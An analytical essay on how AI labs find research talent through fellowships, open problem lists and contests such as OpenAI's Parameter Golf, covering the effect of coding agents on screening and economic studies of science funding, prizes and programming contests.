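The MATS data give some reason to think that the two groups would be similar. In three cohorts, applicants' scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in but had essentially no relation to how mentors later rated them. All the information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. These relationships are weak partly because people who have all passed the same tests differ less than applicants in general. But if reviewers can't predict performance well, luck probably decides many of the places near the line, which is useful for measuring the programme's effect.

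It also helps explain why a lab might pay for a four-month trial. If a lab can learn so little from an application about how someone will do research, watching them do it could be worth $125,000.

Constellation would be a useful partner for such a study because it manages Anthropic's applications and is the contact for applicants to OpenAI's Safety Fellowship. With data from both, researchers could see whether people who narrowly missed one fellowship got into the other. If many did, the comparison would measure the value of one fellowship over another, rather than over no fellowship. Either way, the result would apply to borderline applicants, who may gain more from a place than the strongest applicants, whom a lab might have noticed anyway.

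### OpenAI's programmes and MATS

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship has no hiring rate yet, because it runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI pays fellows a monthly stipend and expects them to produce a substantial result, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Its announcement describes support for independent research and doesn't mention jobs at OpenAI, so a low hiring rate would not mean the programme had failed at its stated purpose.

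OpenAI's earlier programmes had different aims too. From 2018 its Scholars programme paid people from underrepresented groups to study deep learning and complete a project, while its Fellows programme was closer to an apprenticeship. The later Residency was a route to a full-time job for researchers and engineers from other fields. The Residency should have a higher hiring rate than Scholars even if both worked equally well, so it would be misleading to combine the three into one rate and compare it with Anthropic's.

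MATS reports a much higher figure than Anthropic, but for a much broader outcome. It says about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, for any employer, and about 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field. In another notice, MATS specifies that the 80% refers to people who finished before 2025, a sensible cutoff because it gives everyone counted time to find work. The programme is shorter and cheaper than Anthropic's. In autumn 2026, MATS offered ten weeks with $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel.

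MATS has also asked participants what they would have done without it. In its report on the winter of 2023–24, MATS says that 24% might have done alignment research on their own and 13% might have done it with another mentor, while 21% mentioned working at a technology company outside the field. People could give more than one answer, so between 24% and 37% thought they might have done alignment research anyway. The question covered only that winter, and people may guess badly about their own alternatives. Still, a sizeable minority were apparently already entering the field, which makes it plausible that a good share of Anthropic's hires would have come without a fellowship.

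In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The last three, with 75 mentions in total, concern how other people see or know a researcher rather than the researcher's skills. A problem list alone can improve someone's skills and perhaps their CV, but it provides no reference, and Frans had to make his own connection by writing to Schulman. The 123 respondents volunteered and were probably more successful than average, so the survey is better evidence of how a fellowship helps than of how often it does.

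Even founders find it hard to judge what would have happened without the fellowship. In a survey MATS ran in 2024, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The answer about Timaeus, another research organisation started by alumni, began "Very hard to say".

### Paying people who can choose problems

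In November 2026 Anthropic took applications for a more senior programme, the Anthropic Residency, from professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and experienced engineers. Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months and earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, compared with about $200,000 for fellows. They work with frontier models, preferably in Anthropic's San Francisco offices, and get time to study machine learning. Anthropic is now willing to teach the basics of deep learning and how to program them. An earlier Anthropic posting, *Resident*, also sought experts from other technical fields but expected them to have those skills already.

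Anthropic wants senior people because better models make the ability to "frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing" more valuable. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers were also putting more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. A classic problem list is a poor test of such judgement. Solving a listed problem shows that someone can carry out research, but the lab has already decided that the problem is worth solving.

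The Residency only partly follows this reasoning, because residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. That makes sense for a physicist with six weeks and no background in machine learning. But it means Anthropic will have to judge residents' taste in problems indirectly, from how they narrow a question or when they abandon it.

A hiring rate for residents will also be harder to interpret than the one for fellows. A professor may always have intended to return to a university, and Anthropic could probably have recruited some of the founders and engineers directly. Anthropic says it wants residents to be able to continue in AI research full-time, there or elsewhere, so the share who stay in the field would be a fairer measure.

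The duties of another new position, Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, include identifying the most important open problems in the fellow's own field and using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to make progress on them. The position is for people from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, and pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months.

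## Open contests as hiring tests, and the effect of coding agents

OpenAI's Parameter Golf opened on March 18, 2026 and ran for about six weeks. It was the first in a planned series of contests called the Model Craft Challenge. Entrants had to train the best language model they could in at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. The model and its training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes.

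OpenAI provided the training text, the scoring scripts and a simple baseline model to improve on. Entrants changed whatever they liked and publicly submitted their code, training logs and a short explanation for others to read and reuse. OpenAI reproduced each entry on the main leaderboard and checked that it had set a record when it was submitted. On a second, experimental track, OpenAI cared more about whether an idea was technically interesting than about its score.

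### How OpenAI scored the models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. OpenAI tested the models on text they had not trained on. If $p_t$ is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next at position $t$, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes (about one per letter in English), the score in bits per byte is

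$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_t \log_2 p_t$$

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. The score also measures how far the model could compress the text. The baseline scored 1.2244, enough to shrink a million bytes to about 153,000. The winner (username codemath3000) scored 1.0565, enough to shrink them to about 132,000. The best entry on the experimental track scored 1.12.

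OpenAI scored entries per byte because entrants could choose their own tokens. In *Parameter Golf: What Really Works?*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed the contest's public record and found that a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens covers about 2.4 bytes per token, while one of 8,192 covers about 3.7. A model with the larger vocabulary makes fewer but harder predictions, so scores per token would not have been comparable.

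More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions. Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, offered up to $1 million in credits. According to Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*, entrants redeemed 2,700 of the 5,100 credit codes and used only $249,550, or about $92 per redeemed code. Even so, the credits removed an obstacle that solvers had faced in 2016 and 2018, when OpenAI left them to find their own computers.

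### Two techniques that lowered the score

One early gain came from changing only how the model read the test text. The baseline's scoring cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and treated each block separately, so the model predicted the first token of a block with no context and the average token with only about 512 tokens of context. In sliding-window evaluation, the window moves forward 64 tokens at a time and only the newest 64 count toward the score, so each scored token has at least 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032, almost a fifth of the whole improvement from baseline to winner, but it required running the model 16 times as often.

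Another gain came from storing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, less precisely. The baseline used 8 bits per weight. At 6 bits, each weight takes up three-quarters of the space, which freed roughly 4 megabytes. Entrants used the space to go from 9 layers to 11 and to make the layers wider. But 6 bits allow only 64 different values instead of 256, and rounding a finished model that coarsely makes it worse. So entrants had the model practise with rounded weights during training. If $w$ is the exact weight, $\Delta$ the gap between allowed values and $L$ the model's error, they used

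$$\hat{w} = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}}$$

The model makes its predictions with the rounded weight $\hat{w}$, so it learns to compensate for the rounding. A tiny change in $w$ usually leaves $\hat{w}$ unchanged, so the true slope is almost always zero and the model would learn nothing from it. The second formula therefore deliberately ignores the rounding when computing the slope.

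Neither idea was new to machine learning, and most of the progress came from combining many known methods. The best score on the leaderboard fell by about 0.10 in the first five days, by about 0.06 in the next 30, and by less than 0.01 in the last eight. An entrant who arrived in late April and copied the best public entry would have scored far better than an inventive entrant in the first week.

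Paudel and Sheshappanavar found a similar selection effect when they compared techniques. Entries that used GPTQ, a careful way of rounding weights after training, scored 0.155 better on average than entries that did not. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, however, those with GPTQ did slightly worse on average. GPTQ had become standard by the time scores were that good, so most of its apparent gain came from comparing late entries with early ones. The clearest exception was an old method that blends the model's predictions with counts of which tokens tend to follow which. It was still associated with a gain of 0.080 among those 429 entries. Entrants reported many of these scores themselves, but the same problem applies to hiring, since a recruiter who looked for the techniques in the winning entries would partly be favoring people who entered late.

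### What OpenAI offered entrants

OpenAI let entrants who did particularly well opt in to conversations with its recruiters. This was less than the "full-time job" that Sherry described as the reward in *Want a Job at OpenAI?*, an article in the business magazine Inc. Under the contest's terms (OpenAI, 2026), the leaderboard was "for entertainment purposes only", and OpenAI could offer opportunities at its sole discretion, regardless of rank. It could also use the entries to consider people for jobs.

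OpenAI advertised its cohort of junior researchers on March 20, two days after the contest opened. The jobs were permanent and paid $295,000 a year plus equity. New hires would spend a month in a research bootcamp, then join a team. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* posting listed "top or novel performance" in one of the company's own challenges among the preferred qualifications. Under that wording, a recruiter could prefer someone with an original idea and a mediocre score. Will DePue, an OpenAI researcher, told Inc. that the company was looking for people who tried "weird and interesting and exciting things". DePue had dropped out of college and learned much of his machine learning from online videos.

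The cohort was due to start on June 3. OpenAI reviewed applications as they arrived but did not finalize the leaderboard until May 4, so an entrant who waited for the result had 30 days to get through interviews and start work in San Francisco. Some of the places had probably been filled by then. Entrants also needed the right to work in the United States and had to be at least 18, which excluded most high-school students, the group Frans and Knight came from.

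OpenAI later wrote that the contest had become a "meaningful talent discovery surface". It has not published how many entrants it interviewed or hired, and the phrase could describe one excellent hire or twenty. The computing credits, which Runpod sponsored, were a small sum by recruiting standards. If OpenAI hired even five entrants, the credits would come to about $50,000 per hire, compared with the rough estimate of $360,000 per hire for Anthropic's fellowship. The $50,000 excludes the considerable time OpenAI's staff spent checking entries.

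### The NanoGPT speedrun and Keller Jordan

The closest forerunner of Parameter Golf is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that no lab ran. Entrants train a small copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, supplied the starting program in 2024, which took the equivalent of 45 minutes. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, set up the competition to beat it. By January 2025 the record was about 3 minutes, and later that year it reached 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By August 2026 it was about 1 minute 14 seconds. For Parameter Golf, OpenAI instead fixed the time and size and had entrants compete on quality.

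Jordan and other participants also produced Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. The usual optimizer, Adam, treats a layer's weights as one long list of numbers. But a layer's weights form a matrix, and so do the adjustments that training suggests for them. Such a matrix $G$ can always be split into directions and strengths:

$$G = U \Sigma V^{\top} \quad \longrightarrow \quad U V^{\top}$$

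$U$ and $V$ hold the directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each one. Muon drops $\Sigma$, so the update moves equally far in every direction instead of mostly in the strongest few. This lets Muon take larger steps without making training unstable. Calculating the exact update is slow, so Jordan and colleagues used an approximation, which mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute later improved. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, later released a model trained with Muon, and many Parameter Golf entrants used versions of it.

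The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) confirms that Jordan now works at OpenAI, but mentions the job only in passing and does not describe how it came about. Muon is a very plausible reason, because anyone could see from the speedrun that it worked. But Jordan organised a contest and helped invent something that labs wanted, which is much more than solving a problem somebody else had set. OpenAI could easily have learned of Muon without any contest for recruits. His case supports the idea that public, checkable work attracts labs, but it is weak evidence about an ordinary entrant's chances.

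### What coding agents changed

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code with little human help. The vast majority of Parameter Golf's entrants mentioned using one. OpenAI thought agents let more people take part, since they could set up experiments and explain unfamiliar code, and made speculative ideas easy enough to try.

Coding agents also made the entries harder to judge. Many entries were small changes to the one leading the leaderboard at the time. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions. Its staff could not read them all, so they built a bot on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to sort new entries and flag some for human review.

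The final check still required considerable judgement. An OpenAI organiser with the username cocohearts used Codex to scan 192 late entries and proposed a list of records to add. In the discussion under cocohearts (2026), *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*, another entrant pointed out, based on a single number in a training log, that the model behind one of them had been trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents. The organiser then removed the entry, whose score of 1.0567 would otherwise have been among the best in the contest.

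The winning entry also caused an argument. Minutes before the deadline, codemath3000 submitted six variants without finished results, and later closed five of them. A competitor objected that this allowed an entrant to submit many guesses and keep the one that happened to do well. codemath3000 replied that the variants were a small, planned test of two settings already known to help, and that there was no time to run them one after another. OpenAI accepted the entry because its code had been public before the deadline. The leading scores differed by less than a thousandth of a bit per byte, which is much too small a difference to rank people by.

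Aiden, an AI agent built by the company Weco, set seven records, the most of any entrant, while the most successful person set three (AI Engineer, 2026). Jiang (2026), in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, counts 47 accepted record entries and calls Aiden a prolific contributor that OpenAI "could not hire". OpenAI's terms ruled out entries generated by a bot or "other automated means", but OpenAI evidently did not apply this rule to agents, and it later praised an entry from the account Aiden used.

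Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments on a single machine in 22 days, or one every 24 minutes around the clock. If the machine had eight H100s, like the contest's own, it used over 4,200 chip-hours. Even at a dollar per chip-hour, that would have cost more than four times the largest credit an entrant could get. A high rank therefore partly reflected how much computing an entrant could afford. But OpenAI could have hired the people who built Aiden, and building an agent that does research may be closer to what a lab needs than fitting a model into 16 megabytes.

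Copying didn't make all the entries alike. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found 222 combinations of the 12 most common techniques among the 429 best entries, and the most popular combination appeared in 6% of those entries. OpenAI praised one entrant simply for identifying which earlier improvements mattered and combining them cleanly. The public record also shows who introduced an idea. For example, an entrant called aquariouseworkman introduced SmearGate and BigramHash, two features that each appeared in over 500 submissions. That history is probably more useful to a recruiter than the ranking, although agents that copy indiscriminately can make a mediocre idea popular too.

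### The screening example with coding agents

In the earlier example of a list with 10,000 readers, a solver had a 51% chance of being hireable. Suppose that with coding agents 90% of the 200 hireable readers succeed, and 30% of the others. These numbers are invented too. Then

$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.018}{0.312} \approx 0.06$$

| | Before coding agents | With coding agents |
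|---|---|---|
| Hireable readers who solve a problem | 100 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Other readers who solve a problem | 98 of 9,800 | 2,940 of 9,800 |
| Chance that a solver is hireable | 51% | 6% |
| Chance that a non-solver is hireable | 1% | 0.3% |

The lab now receives 3,120 solutions instead of 198, and it has to interview about 17 solvers to find one it wants. Hireable people solve the problem more often than before, but the rate among everyone else has risen by a much larger factor, so the ratio between the two rates has fallen from 50 to 3. A missing solution has become more informative, because the lab would now lose only 20 of the 200 people it wants by ignoring everyone who sent nothing. Solving the problem becomes something like a minimum requirement, as a degree often is.

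A second test could fix this. Suppose the lab asks each solver to explain and extend the solution in a live conversation, and 60% of the hireable solvers and 3% of the others do it well. Then 108 hireable people and 88 others pass, so the chance that someone who passes is hireable is back to 55%. But the lab would have to hold 3,120 conversations, and it published the list to avoid that much work.

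OpenAI has not said how many Parameter Golf entrants it would want to hire, so the real rates are unknown. In a ranked contest, unlike a problem that people either solve or don't, the lab can consider only the top few entrants. That helps as long as the best people with agents still do clearly better than an agent alone.

### A hiring test that Claude learned to pass

Anthropic has measured this with a test for applicants to its performance engineering jobs, which involve making AI models run faster on their chips. In November 2023 it needed more of these engineers, so Tristan Hume, a lead on the team, asked on Twitter for people to get in touch. More promising candidates replied than the team could interview, so Hume spent two weeks designing a take-home test. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* explains that candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated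 chip and were scored on the number of clock cycles it took. They could use AI tools, as they would at work.

Over 1,000 people have completed the test and Anthropic has hired dozens of them, or about 4% if "dozens" means about 40. The top candidate in the first group soon worked around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree with little else on their résumés. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI has offered for its lists or its contest, because Anthropic gave the test to everyone in the same way and knows roughly how many took it. It doesn't prove that scores predict performance, because Anthropic never saw how the people it rejected would have done in the job. The candidates had already applied, so the test sorted applicants but did not attract them.

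| Version | Time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program on a simulated chip | 4 hours | Claude Opus 4 did better than almost all candidates |
| A harder version, starting where Opus 4 struggled | 2 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best candidate |
| Rearranging data in a chip's memory (never used) | Not set | Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think |
| Puzzles with a tiny set of unusual instructions | Not stated | Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried |

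Even before Opus 4, more than half the candidates would have done better by giving the whole test to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hume rejected a ban on AI because it would have been hard to enforce and would have made the test unlike the job. Hume also rejected requiring candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin. People spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, and by then Claude is far ahead, so their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

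The memory problem came from Hume's own work, and engineers everywhere have struggled with similar problems, so Claude had plenty of examples to draw on. The replacement is deliberately strange and asks for programs with as few instructions as possible, in a language so restricted that ordinary habits don't work. Candidates also have to decide for themselves whether to build a debugging tool. Hume regretted that the new test was less like real work, but thought that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

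Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work fairly well. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the test can identify good candidates who have little past work to show, which is where a test is most useful. In January 2026, Hume also wondered how long the puzzles would stay useful. A test that Opus 4.5 could not pass may well be easy for later models.

Anthropic then published the old test as an open challenge without a time limit, in effect a one-problem list used for recruiting. Anyone who got below 1,487 cycles could email their code and a résumé. Claude Opus 4.5 had needed 11.5 hours to reach that number, and the fastest human solution was substantially better than any Claude had produced. But in the same article Hume reported that Opus 4.5 had since reached 1,363 cycles with an improved setup. An applicant with a similar setup and enough time could therefore have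 passed Anthropic's threshold without understanding the solution.

### Tasks that still separate candidates

Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* that by July 2026 an OpenAI researcher was calling GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns. Frans and Knight got internships after working on listed problems. If the comparison is even roughly right, a lab can no longer learn much about someone from their solution to a problem as hard as the ones Frans and Knight took on.

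Problems with a clear goal and an automatic score used to be the best ones for screening applicants, and they are now the most exposed to coding agents. Researchers at Anthropic built agents that propose ideas, run experiments and learn from the results, and had them work on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers. OpenAI had offered outsiders grants to work on the same subject in 2023, and it was on Anthropic's list in 2025. A lab that can specify a problem this well may now prefer to give it to its own agents.

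People still had an advantage in supervising agents, at least with the models Prime Intellect, an AI company, tried on a version of the speedrun where entrants could change little except the optimizer. Claude Opus kept stopping and did not continue on its own, while Codex never stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Someone who notices this and redirects the agent shows useful judgement. A recruiter would have to read the history of the work to see that judgement, because a lucky entrant could get the same final score.

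Labs could also test how well applicants check results, by giving them an impressive result with a hidden flaw and asking whether they believe it. OpenAI's automated review missed the leaked test documents that an entrant spotted, but one missed leak is little evidence that agents are generally bad at such work. A lab would also have to try each new model on the test first, as Hume did.

A harder problem, by Hume's description, is that Anthropic's performance engineers now spend their time on work that is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background: difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to verify that those systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Anthropic's researchers similarly think that vague, risky projects need human judgement most, and such projects have no leaderboard. A lab can still publish them as open problems, but its own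 researchers would have to read the answers and talk to the people who wrote them. That favours a fellowship, or Anthropic's newer Residency, over an open contest, and it means applicants again have to persuade somebody to consider them before they have done the work.

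## What studies of science funding and contests outside AI labs add

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of an AI lab's problem list. Economists have done the closest careful research, on health-research grants, Victorian prizes for farm machines, programming contests and scientists' job offers. They measured outcomes such as whether people changed topic and how hard they tried, but not whether a published problem got anyone a job.

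### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. But it also publishes calls for work on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2–3 million for each call. These calls resemble problem lists with money attached. NIH staff use them partly to cover topics on which the agency has no active grants, much as Anthropic's team listed work it lacked the capacity to do.

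Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, concluded that even a small change requires a lot of funding. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers and then looked at who applied. In simplified form, his model was

$$P(\text{apply}) = a + \sigma S + \varphi M + \delta N$$

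$S$ is the similarity between the call and the scientist's earlier work, $M$ is the money on offer and $N$ is the number of rivals the scientist expects. Without $N$, the model would underestimate the appeal of money, because a large sum also attracts rivals, who put some people off. A scientist stays equally likely to apply to a less familiar topic if the money rises enough to make up for it, and 1% more money makes up for a loss of similarity of

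$$\frac{\varphi M}{\sigma S} \text{ percent}$$

In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) puts this figure at about 0.1, so 10% more money persuades a scientist to move about 1% away from familiar work. If the relationship is linear, a 30% move takes 300% more money, or a grant four times as large. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a 30% move would cost roughly $4 million, far more than any of the NIH's common grants.

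The appendix to the 2020 paper gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The virologist might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys or, a little further away, a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Myers estimates that the virologist would want about four times the funding to choose the DNA vaccine. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier abstract in which he put the extra cost of such a step at $1 million a year. Scientists whose work was in the top percentile of similarity to the topic responded about 100 times as strongly as those at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

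Myers also compared scientists who had submitted equally good proposals but had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. This comparison removes much of the selection effect, as the cut-off design for fellowships would. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. In 2019 he wrote that both effects faded after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he described the change of direction as persistent, so it is unclear how long that change lasts.

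Other research also suggests that researchers rarely move far for money. In *Defensive Hiring*, a study of US patents from 1970 to 2019, a 1% rise in the average value of a field's patents attracted only 0.14% more inventors to it, and the response was weaker after 1995. Moving may also make the work worse. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), which covers millions of papers and patents, finds that the impact of new research falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that targeted funding could lead to less impactful research by moving people temporarily out of familiar areas. However, Myers found that more productive scientists applied for the targeted NIH grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

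The $4 million figure doesn't apply to AI labs' lists. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, whereas an AI researcher can rent computers by the hour. A student also has no established research programme to abandon, although learning the basics takes time. Coding agents probably make a new topic easier for everyone to enter. The finding that closeness matters more than money is more likely to apply, at least to established AI researchers, because they have also built up specialised knowledge.

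The NIH also publishes calls with no money set aside, which are its nearest equivalent to a problem list that offers no funding. Myers left these out because their format varied widely and many concerned conferences or training. His estimates therefore come only from calls with money set aside, and he did not measure how scientists respond when a funder only names a topic.

### Medals and money at farm shows

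From 1839, the Royal Agricultural Society of England announced, a year before each annual show, which kinds of farm machine it would reward. In 1856 it offered £500 for a steam cultivator that could economically replace the plough or the spade. Its engineers tested the entries, sometimes on working farms. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected a century of these records, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, and matched them to British patents. They measured how entries and patents in each category changed with the prizes on offer.

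| Change in the prizes announced | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much money | 7% more | Less than 1% more |
| One more medal of any kind | 12% more | 8% more |
| One more gold medal | 53% more | 12–16% more |

The cash prizes were modest, averaging about a third of the price of a winning machine. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same raised entries by 23%, but raising their value did not. Inventors seem to have wanted the society's mark of approval, which they could use in advertising.

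The patent results cover 1856 to 1872 because in those years the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a schedule it had set in 1855. In other years it could have chosen categories where inventors were already busy, which would have made the prizes look more effective than they were. Yet Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents over the whole century, even though favouring busy categories would have pushed the estimate up. They suggest that the rotation made the prizes work better by giving inventors more warning.

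During the rotation, inventors who never entered the shows also patented more in the announced categories, and an additional gold medal was associated with 36% more patents valuable enough for their owners to pay a renewal fee. This is the most relevant result for a list without prizes. Brunt and colleagues suggest that inventors learned from the prize schedule which kinds of machine might be profitable. If so, an announcement can influence people who never respond to it, and a lab that counted only the solutions it received would underestimate its list's effect. But the society offered prizes in every category it announced, so the study can't separate the effect of naming a problem from the effect of rewarding a solution.

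The gold medal figures are fragile because the society announced only 16 gold medals in the years the data cover, and some of the effects disappear once the calculation accounts for money. Inventors may also have patented more because they feared that rivals at the show would copy them, or they may have held back inventions until the right year. In 2011 Brunt and colleagues wrote that inventors moving from other categories could not explain the increase in patents, but in the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas wrote that such movement could partly explain the increase. This movement would be a success for a lab that wants to attract research to its own questions, but it adds less to research as a whole.

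A famous lab can offer something like the society's medal, but a problem list mainly gives prestige to a problem, not to a person as a medal does. OpenAI offered solvers a much weaker reward, a link on a page that it later stopped updating. Proper recognition also takes a lot of resources to organise. By 1878 the society's trials cost about £2,000 a year, a heavy burden on its finances, and OpenAI had a similar problem when it checked entries to Parameter Golf.

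### How rivals affect effort in programming contests

TopCoder runs regular contests in which a computer scores algorithms written by programmers. It divides the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who compete on the same problem. Room sizes vary because entrants don't divide evenly and some fail to turn up. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used this variation to study 9,661 room contests on 645 problems between 2001 and 2007. They compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for the entrants' past performance.

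Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points, or 1.6% of the typical average, probably because people try less hard when they have less chance of winning. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower the average by about 8%. But the best score in the room barely changed, because each extra competitor also added a chance of an excellent solution.

Suppose each of $n$ entrants has an independent chance $p$ of finding an excellent solution. The chance that at least one of them does is

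$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 100 entrants each have an independent 1% chance of producing an excellent solution, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If the number of entrants doubles and discouragement halves each entrant's chance, the result is still 63%. A larger contest is therefore more likely to produce an excellent solution unless discouragement is that severe.

The benefit of adding competitors depended on the problem. About half of TopCoder's problems belonged to a single area, such as simple mathematics, and had a standard method. On these, each additional competitor lowered the best score by about 5.5 points. On problems that combined several areas, where the right approach was less obvious, each additional competitor raised the best score by about 2.2 points. The average score on these problems still fell, but by less.

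Rivals lowered the average score about as much in contests without cash prizes as in the roughly one-third that offered them. Many entrants cared a great deal about their ranking, which other members discussed on public message boards.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants whom TopCoder had assigned to rooms at random in 755 programming contests. Most did worse with more rivals, but the most skilled did better. The Innovation Growth Lab adds in its summary of the study that more rivals hardly affected the least skilled. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* offers an explanation for the top group's improvement. With more entrants, the best rival is likely to score higher, so a strong competitor has to work harder to win.

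A larger contest should make it easier for a lab to identify the best entrants, because it should widen the gap between them and those in the middle. However, the problems that benefit most from having many entrants may be worse for identifying the most able one. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the highest-rated competitor's chance of winning fell by 7% with each additional area a problem covered, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

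TopCoder's contests were also short, and each room had far fewer competitors than an open contest run by an AI lab. Someone who faces 1,000 rivals may react differently from someone who faces 19. In Parameter Golf, many entrants made small changes to the leading public entry, so 100 more entrants added far fewer than 100 independent attempts.

### Whether scientists accept less pay for open research

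In 2016 Sutskever defended sharing research at OpenAI partly as a way to recruit. Economists have studied the same idea by asking whether scientists accept lower pay from employers that let them take part in open science, for example by publishing. Comparing different people's salaries is misleading because able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

Suppose an able scientist is offered $150,000 at a company that allows publishing and $160,000 at one that does not, while a less able scientist has a single offer of $120,000 from a company that does not. These figures are invented. The able scientist, the only one with a choice, would have to give up $10,000 to publish. Yet comparing all three offers makes freedom to publish seem to go with higher pay, because the one publishing job pays $150,000 and the other two average $140,000.

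Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers made to the same person. As Myers sets out in his slides, Stern's calculation was

$$w_{ij} = \theta_i + \theta_s \, \text{science}_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the pay that employer $j$ offers person $i$, and $\text{science}_{ij}$ is 1 if the job involves open science and 0 if not. The term $\theta_i$ captures everything that makes a person valuable to all employers, so $\theta_s$ measures the difference in pay between the two kinds of job for the same person. Stern found that $\theta_s$ was negative, which means scientists accept less pay for this freedom.

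The method assumes that a person's job offers are all equally serious and that people with several offers resemble those with one. The result also depends on how much employers benefit from open science. Employers may gain from it and pass on part of the gain as higher pay, so a discount appears only if scientists value the freedom more than that pay increase. The discount could be small or absent at AI labs because they compete so hard for researchers.

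Scientists also want to publish for different reasons. In *The Price of Silence*, those who valued publishing mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less extra pay to give it up than those who valued it for advancing knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more extra pay than others did. A lab known for openness might therefore have its largest advantage with the people it most wants to hire.

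A problem list can contribute to that reputation, but readers can't tell from it whether they could publish once they worked at the lab. In its lists, OpenAI asked outsiders to share their solutions but didn't promise employees that they could publish. The pay studies are better evidence for letting staff publish than for publishing a list of problems.

### Predictions for a list, a funded call and a contest

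Myers's results suggest that few established researchers would respond to a bare list unless the topic was already close to their work. Students should respond more readily, because they have less to give up. The traced solutions to OpenAI's 2016 list fit this fairly well. Frans and Knight were still at school, and the Harvard team that turned pictures into LaTeX had a general method that it could also apply to web pages. But three cases are too few to test the prediction, and people who solved problems for other reasons may have left no record.

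A bare list offers no money, but a reader may count on some chance of a job. Suppose a student expects to earn $150,000 elsewhere and thinks that a solution would raise the chance of getting a $295,000 job at the lab by one percentage point. The expected gain in the first year is only

$$0.01 \times (\$295{,}000 - \$150{,}000) = \$1{,}450$$

That is far less than the sums in Myers's study, but more than ten times the $110 that TopCoder's prize-winners received on average. It could be enough to get someone to work on a problem that takes a weekend and is interesting anyway, but probably not on one that takes six months. Rivals should discourage people less than they would in a contest, since OpenAI was willing to accept several solutions to the same problem.

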